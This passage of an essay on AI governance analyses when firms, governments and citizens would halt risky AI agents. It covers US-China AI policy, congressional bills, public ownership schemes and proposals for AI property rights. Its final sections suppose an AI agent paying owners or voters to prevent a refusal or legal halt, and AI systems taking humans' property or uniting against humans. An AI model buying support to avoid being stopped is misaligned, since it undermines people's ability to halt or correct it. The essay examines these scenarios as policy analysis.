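Ten competing firms may all prefer a general halt and still carry on, but a government can order every firm in its territory to stop and check that they do. Suppose two governments replace the ten owners in the earlier example, each controlling half of the danger and counting gains and losses as O does. Stopping alone is then worthwhile for a government when the chance of a loss of control exceeds about 13%, compared with 42% for an owner.

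Rivalry can undo that improvement. If a government would lose a further 20 by falling behind the other state, for example because the rival could then coerce it, the threshold rises to 47%. People who want slower development at home then face opponents who may share their fears about AI but fear the other country more. A halt could benefit citizens of both countries, yet each group may support its own government and AI firms in refusing one.

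American chip policy shows that a state's financial interest in AI can conflict with its rivalry with other states. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, which the US government had restricted for security reasons, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports that some Republicans objected, and that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to make Congress review such export licences.

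On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Even so, both governments now treat some AI systems as national assets that a private owner may not move abroad without permission.

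The United States also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit with China in September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China said that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

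These agreements cover the two governments' clearest common interest, since neither wants agents it can't control. A channel for incidents could help if one side's agents broke into the other's systems and the victim had to decide whether it was under attack. But neither government announced any limit on how fast it would develop AI, or a way to verify one. The promise to keep AI under human control also doesn't specify which humans, so both governments could honour it while most of their citizens lost their bargaining power.

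People in countries without a leading AI developer have even less influence. Their governments could lose taxes on wages without gaining taxes on AI profits. They also have no vote in Washington or Beijing, whose export controls may limit which agents they can use.

### Elections

Voters can have power without being economically productive. Retired people do little paid work, yet Social Security and Medicare, the main US programmes for them, account for more than a third of federal spending, and politicians are afraid to cut either. This is a serious problem for the view that governments care mainly about people who bring in money. But pensioners differ from citizens of a highly automated state, because they live among workers who expect to retire, and the state still depends on those workers. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue in such a state but matter less as politicians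 come to rely on AI systems to write and interpret laws.

For now, governments that benefit from AI wealth still regulate and sue AI firms. The top 1% of earners pay roughly 40% of California's personal income tax, and many of them work in technology. Yet California passed a law regulating the most capable AI models in 2025 and sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so the industry's importance to the state may have influenced its policy.

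Federal concern about the dangers of AI grew before the midterms, so elections were only one cause of the change. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the Trump administration dismissed the security risks of AI for months and changed course after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that by October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

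Three proposals now lead the debate in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Backers and status | Who evaluates models | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|---|
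| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat; revised version of a July bill | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat; introduced on 3 December | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Two House Democrats and one Republican; discussion draft | Government staff inside AI companies | Models that fail safety standards or seem unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capabilities beyond a set rate |

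The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but it has lost its formal Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte. MONITOR would largely write into law the approvals that the administration already requires in practice. SAFE goes furthest. Its limits on capability growth could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which would impose on every American developer the kind of restraint that Anthropic was unwilling to keep alone.

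As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three proposals address danger, not the division of income. In the worked example, they could lower the chance of a loss of control, but H would still get 1.5 at *t* = 9. They would also place the new regulator in the department that holds the government's shares in Intel, without necessarily separating the roles of regulator and shareholder.

None of the three bills is law, and any that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but to enact a bill they will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed SAFE in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028, after the next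 presidential election.

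## Would changing who owns AI agents unite humans?

The three bills before Congress would not change who receives the income from AI agents. Other proposals would give everyone a share of that income, so that owners and non-owners have less to disagree about. A few writers go further and would let AI agents own property.

### Sharing the owner's income

In the worked example at *t* = 9, the owner O gets 10.5 from running the agent and the non-owners H get 1.5. If they jointly refuse, each gets 3. Suppose a law gives H a share *s* of O's 10.5. H then gets 1.5 + 10.5*s*, and O keeps 10.5 × (1 − *s*). As before, *q* is the chance that humans lose control of the agent, in which case both sides earn nothing and lose 100.

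| Share given to H | O's income | H's income | O prefers refusal if *q* is above | H prefers refusal if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 1.5 | 6.8% | Prefers it at any *q* |
| 5% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 6.3% | Prefers it at any *q* |
| 1/7 | 9 | 3 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 3/7 | 6 | 6 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1/2 | 5.25 | 6.75 | 2.1% | 3.5% |

Once the share exceeds one-seventh, H earns more than 3 and no longer wants to refuse a safe agent. At three-sevenths, each side gets 6 from a safe agent. Each side's expected payoff from running the agent is then 6 − 106*q*, which is less than 3 when *q* exceeds 3/106, or about 2.8%. Owners and non-owners who agreed about the danger would therefore also agree about whether to run the agent.

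Owners (O) and non-owners (H) would agree partly because non-owners had become less cautious. When the risk *q* is 2%, H wants to stop the agent if H has no share, but wants to keep it running if H has a three-sevenths share. O becomes more cautious because it has less to gain, so it would now stop the agent at a *q* of 4%. Their thresholds meet at 2.8% because above that risk O and H together do better by refusing.

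The effect of sharing the income therefore depends on who can stop the agent. If only O can, sharing makes everyone safer because O stops the agent sooner. But if voters can force a halt, sharing could remove the majority for stopping an agent with a 2% chance of ending in disaster.

An owner who feared a forced halt would have good reason to offer a share, because giving up one-seventh would leave O with 9 instead of 3. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation. If *q* were above 2.8% and everyone knew it, no offer could satisfy both sides, because 12 units would not be enough to compensate them. But voters may not know *q*, and the trials in Israel and England suggest that owning shares can change people's opinions as well as their income.

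H needs a larger share as agents become more independent. It stops preferring refusal at (*t* − 6)/(*t* + 12), and the two incomes are equal at *t*/(*t* + 12). When agents can replace everyone and *t* reaches 12, those shares are a quarter and a half. (At *t* = 9, if H also received its share of the 3 that O earns without the agent, H would need a fifth to stop preferring refusal, and about three-fifths for the two sides to agree about risk.)

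Sharing the income also does not stop owners from competing. If each of the ten rival owners gave up three-sevenths of that income, each would still carry on alone until *q* passed 23%, compared with 42% without the transfer. A public fund with enough votes in all ten firms could do more, because it could make them stop together.

### Cheques, funds and shares

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) compares the main ways a government could share the income in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human jobs, including physical ones. Trammell and Ho argue that these schemes differ mainly in how much control citizens get over the capital that produces the income.

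| Scheme | What citizens receive | What citizens control | How a government could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Regular cash | Their votes in elections | Cut the payment in a budget |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | Their votes in elections; the state votes the shares | Keep the fund and spend its income on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, with dividends | Shareholder votes, if the shares carry them | Take property from every citizen |
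| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Equipment of their own, with its income | The power to redirect it or shut it down | Seize the equipment before its owners switch it off |

A shareholder also has some protection if a company moves abroad. The government may lose the tax that pays for a basic income, while a fund or a citizen with shares still receives dividends.

More individual control does not always mean more total control. Millions of people with a few shares each seldom vote together, so Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic fund might influence companies more if it used its votes aggressively. Shares can also come without votes, as Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic normally do.

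Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous. They include kill switches as an extreme case, in which people who no longer work could still strike by turning off machines. In the worked example, a credible threat to do this would, at *t* = 9, bring non-owners as much as a three-sevenths share.

The usual worry about basic income is that a state might stop paying people whose work it no longer needs, but Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Besides pensioners, they point to wealthy taxpayers, who in effect police one another because each one's taxes fund the courts that make the rest pay. Still, they understand why people would want a stronger guarantee than the continued cooperation of the wealthy.

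Citizens who want that guarantee could buy shares with their basic income, but Trammell and Ho note that people may save too little and that a state can manage investments more cheaply than millions of individuals can. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, but a person deciding whether to sell has little reason to consider that. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher. Many sold theirs cheaply, and control of the companies soon became concentrated. A scheme that gave people AI shares would probably have to restrict sales.

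### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982, with adults and children getting the same amount. The state owns the land above its largest oil field and puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. The state constitution forbids spending the fund's principal but lets the legislature decide how to use the earnings.

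For more than thirty years, a formula set the total dividend at roughly half of the fund's average annual income. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state with a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year, and the legislature has since divided the fund's annual payout between dividends and public services. The dividend in 2025 was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much.

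The capital in Alaska's sovereign fund has been much safer than residents' income from it. The state reduced the dividend even though voters cared a great deal about it and most of them still had work. This is some evidence that a sovereign fund is less secure for residents than individual shares, though a legislature could also heavily tax individual dividends.

Alaska is weaker evidence on whether a dividend makes people loyal to an industry, because the fund's income no longer depends mainly on oil. Norway has gone further in separating its fund's income from oil. The fund invests only abroad, and in 2019 the government decided to sell the fund's shares in companies that specialise in oil exploration and production. A public AI fund could likewise sell AI shares and buy others. People would then lose less if the AI industry crashed or if they voted to halt it, but the fund would give up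 its votes in AI companies and some of the gains from their growth.

### Proposals for American AI companies

Sam Altman's suggestion that each leading developer give up 5% of its equity follows Alaska's example, according to Morin (2026). OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $320 per American household, and the yearly income from it would be far smaller. In the worked example, a 5% share raises H's income from 1.5 to 2, so H would still prefer refusal.

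Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The fund holding this stock would begin with direct payments to Americans and later help pay for health care, education and housing. The LPE Project, a network of scholars who study law and political economy, explains that the companies would issue new shares to pay the tax, and values the public's half at $7 trillion. That is about $53,000 per household, so an annual payout of 4% would give each household about $2,100 a year.

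If a company issues as many new shares as it already has, each existing shareholder's stake falls by half. Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic, for example, would become 7.3%. But owning half of the stock doesn't guarantee control. Unless the law overrode their special voting rights, Anthropic's founders and trustees could still choose its whole board. Sanders would give the government voting shares and equal representation on each board, so that it could block decisions that harm the public.

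The LPE Project argues that the fund could regularly sell shares without weakening its influence. That could work for a few years, but a fund that sold 4% of its holding every year would own only a third of each company after ten years.

Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% of people surveyed supported making AI companies hand over half of their stock. However, Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found that no legal mechanism for a public stake existed.

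Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that owning AI companies would give the government a reason to make sure they never fail. The worked example gives this objection some support, because a half share makes H more tolerant of risk than O. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, warns of nationalisation. His warning applies much more to a plan with board seats than to Altman's.

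The government's stake in Intel is a milder arrangement. According to *Wind of change*, the government exchanged $8.9 billion in grants for 10% of the company, without votes or board seats, and the share price later rose to nearly six times what the government had paid. Americans have received no dividend from that gain. Scott Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, complains that the current proposals have the same defect, since they leave the equity with the government and don't explain how a citizen would earn a stake or receive money from it. This is a little unfair to Sanders, who does promise payments, though his article gives no formula for them.

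The comparison with oil is also open to dispute. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that AI companies are very different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. One clear difference is that Alaska charges for oil from land it already owned, whereas the federal government would take shares in firms that other people built. Sanders replies that the companies trained their models on humanity's books, art and research, often without permission or payment, so the public already has a claim. That is a good argument for some payment, but not for setting it at half or giving it only to Americans.

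### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments from any country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom calls this arrangement close to the status quo, and Anthropic's public offering has since brought the two closer.

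In one version, anyone could buy single-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could own shares with more votes. Each country's total holding might be capped at, say, 20%. To protect foreign investors, the company could spread its data centres over several countries. It could also give foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that any two-thirds of them could halt the machines if the host government broke its promises.

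Bostrom expects powerful people who own shares to oppose nationalisation, and rival countries to have a little less reason to race or use sabotage. In the worked example, this would turn the most influential non-owners into owners. It might make conflict between states less likely, but the remaining non-owners would lose some of their best potential allies. Under his model, the host government would also refrain from imposing special punitive taxes on the company, which would presumably rule out Sanders's plan.

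Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. Someone with $100 to invest could have bought one of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares at the offer price. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them, but 1% of Anthropic would have cost about $11 billion, more than the governments of many poor countries spend in a year.

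His main defence is that the realistic alternatives are worse. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States nationalised AI and gave every American an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. By this measure open investment is slightly more equal. But a poor American would do far better under nationalisation, while a poor Kenyan would get almost nothing from either beyond what taxes and aid brought in.

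Another objection is that directors who owe duties to shareholders will tend to favour speed, since shareholders receive the profits while everyone bears the danger. Selling the shares more widely doesn't solve this if several companies are still racing. Bostrom points out that American boards may consider more than immediate profit, that a public benefit corporation has even more freedom, and that the government can forbid unsafe products. He also describes a version with one dominant company, which could pause without being overtaken but might charge everyone else monopoly prices. He doesn't choose between the two versions.

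In response to the paper, Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that Bostrom's model gives founders and early investors a fortune for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who followed the existing rules, but that higher tax rates on the very largest gains would be compatible with his model.

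Another reader called an early investment in a leading developer a "moral hazard to yourself", because investors lose money if they criticise the company or lobby for rules that reduce its value. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so its early investors now have a lot to lose. Every citizen with a share in a public AI fund would face the same hazard on a smaller scale.

### Rights for AI agents

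All these schemes keep AI agents as human property. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue for harm, as corporations can. They reject a simpler right not to be shut down, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and because it would benefit the systems only by making humans worse off.

A contract between humans and AI systems can benefit both sides. Humans might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, and each side would then have future trade to lose by attacking the other. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell for longer than many people think. Even if AI systems were better at every job, their time might be too valuable to spend on some of them. Letting AI systems own property would also make punishment possible, because a fine wouldn't deter a system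 that owns nothing and expects its owner to switch it off anyway.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a later paper by two of the same authors and a new co-author, keeps humans as owners. It proposes the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and humans own. The company would hold property and answer lawsuits in its own name, and a public record would identify its owners. An AI manager would need a digital certificate to take any legally valid action for the company, and could give other agents limited permission to act. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to choose these agents carefully, since an agent with different goals might waste the company's money and computing power. Companies whose managers chose badly would eventually run out of both.

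This would partly solve the problem that software has no money to pay for the harm it does. A victim could claim against the A-corp's assets and, in some cases, against the person behind it. Non-owners could also look up who profits from an agent. But the owner's stake would be as large as before, so they would have just as much reason to oppose a joint refusal, even though agents now made the daily decisions.

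Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* goes further than the A-corp proposal. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, would let AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own whatever a person can own. Humans would no longer own the agents, but they could still own land, data centres and the companies that make AI.

Even if AI systems do not want to buy human labour, Assadi thinks they would leave humans' property alone because taking it would make all property less secure, including their own. He again uses Alaska as an example. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take the roughly $1 trillion that Alaskans own, but then people in every other state would wonder whether theirs was next. He also cites Soviet Russia after 1917, where industrial output fell by about 80% under a policy of confiscation, although war caused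 part of the fall.

In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan questions this argument. He points out that Alaskans do useful work and resemble other Americans, whereas AI systems could take property from humans who no longer produce anything without taking it from any productive AI system. Assadi replies that today's productive systems will become obsolete too, and won't want a rule that lets others take property from anyone obsolete. Filan doubts this because old AI systems may be much easier to upgrade than humans. Assadi's reply therefore depends on AI systems expecting to become obsolete and still caring about their savings when they do.

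Assadi acknowledges that his argument also depends on change being gradual. He puts the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing jump in AI capabilities at 5–10%, and thinks a powerful society of AI systems would be more likely to rob humans if it met them abruptly. His worst historical case is Tasmania, where British settlers killed or removed a people with much simpler technology and no central authority to negotiate with.

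He doesn't want humans to unite against AI systems. He argues that AI systems without rights have an obvious reason to form a single side, as people in slave revolts did. If they owned property, they would join many coalitions that included humans, and a war between humans and AI would become less likely. On this view, a human bloc could make a dangerous division worse.

### What an agent could buy

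In the worked example, an agent that keeps its own earnings gets 3.5 at *t* = 9, while O gets 6.5 and H gets 2. O still profits from the agent because it owns the computers, but it would join a refusal once *q* passed 3.3% instead of 6.8%. O and H would also have a small reason to unite. Ending ownership therefore makes O's loyalty much less divided, but humans as a whole lose 3.5.

The agent could use its 3.5 to undo this, and would pay up to the full amount to prevent a refusal. If it paid O the whole sum, O would have 10 and would carry on until *q* reached 6.4%. If non-owners were about to win a legal ban, the agent could instead pay them 1 unit, which would raise their income to the 3 they could get by refusing. With property rights, then, the agent would have to pay for support that O now gives it for free.

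Developers might recover the money another way. Assadi argues that a company would have to train agents that willingly repay the cost of making them, which gives it a commercial reason to solve alignment. But the company would profit most from an agent aligned with the company itself. If an agent gave O its whole 3.5 out of loyalty, H would be left with 2, and O would have nearly as much reason to keep going as it has now as an owner.

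Human allies could also be cheap if they competed for the agent's business, as the two towns did. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems are less likely to use their rights to gain power than it seems, because peaceful trade would be worth so much. But their model has a single human player, so it cannot include an agent that pays some humans to act against others. They also think AI systems probably don't need political rights, but an agent that could make contracts could hire lobbyists and buy advertisements unless the law forbade it.

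A government could tax the agent and give the money to non-owners. A tax of 1 would raise H's income to 3, as the bribe would, and H would likewise lose the money if humans stopped using the agent. But the agent couldn't choose who received the money, or stop paying people who campaigned against it.
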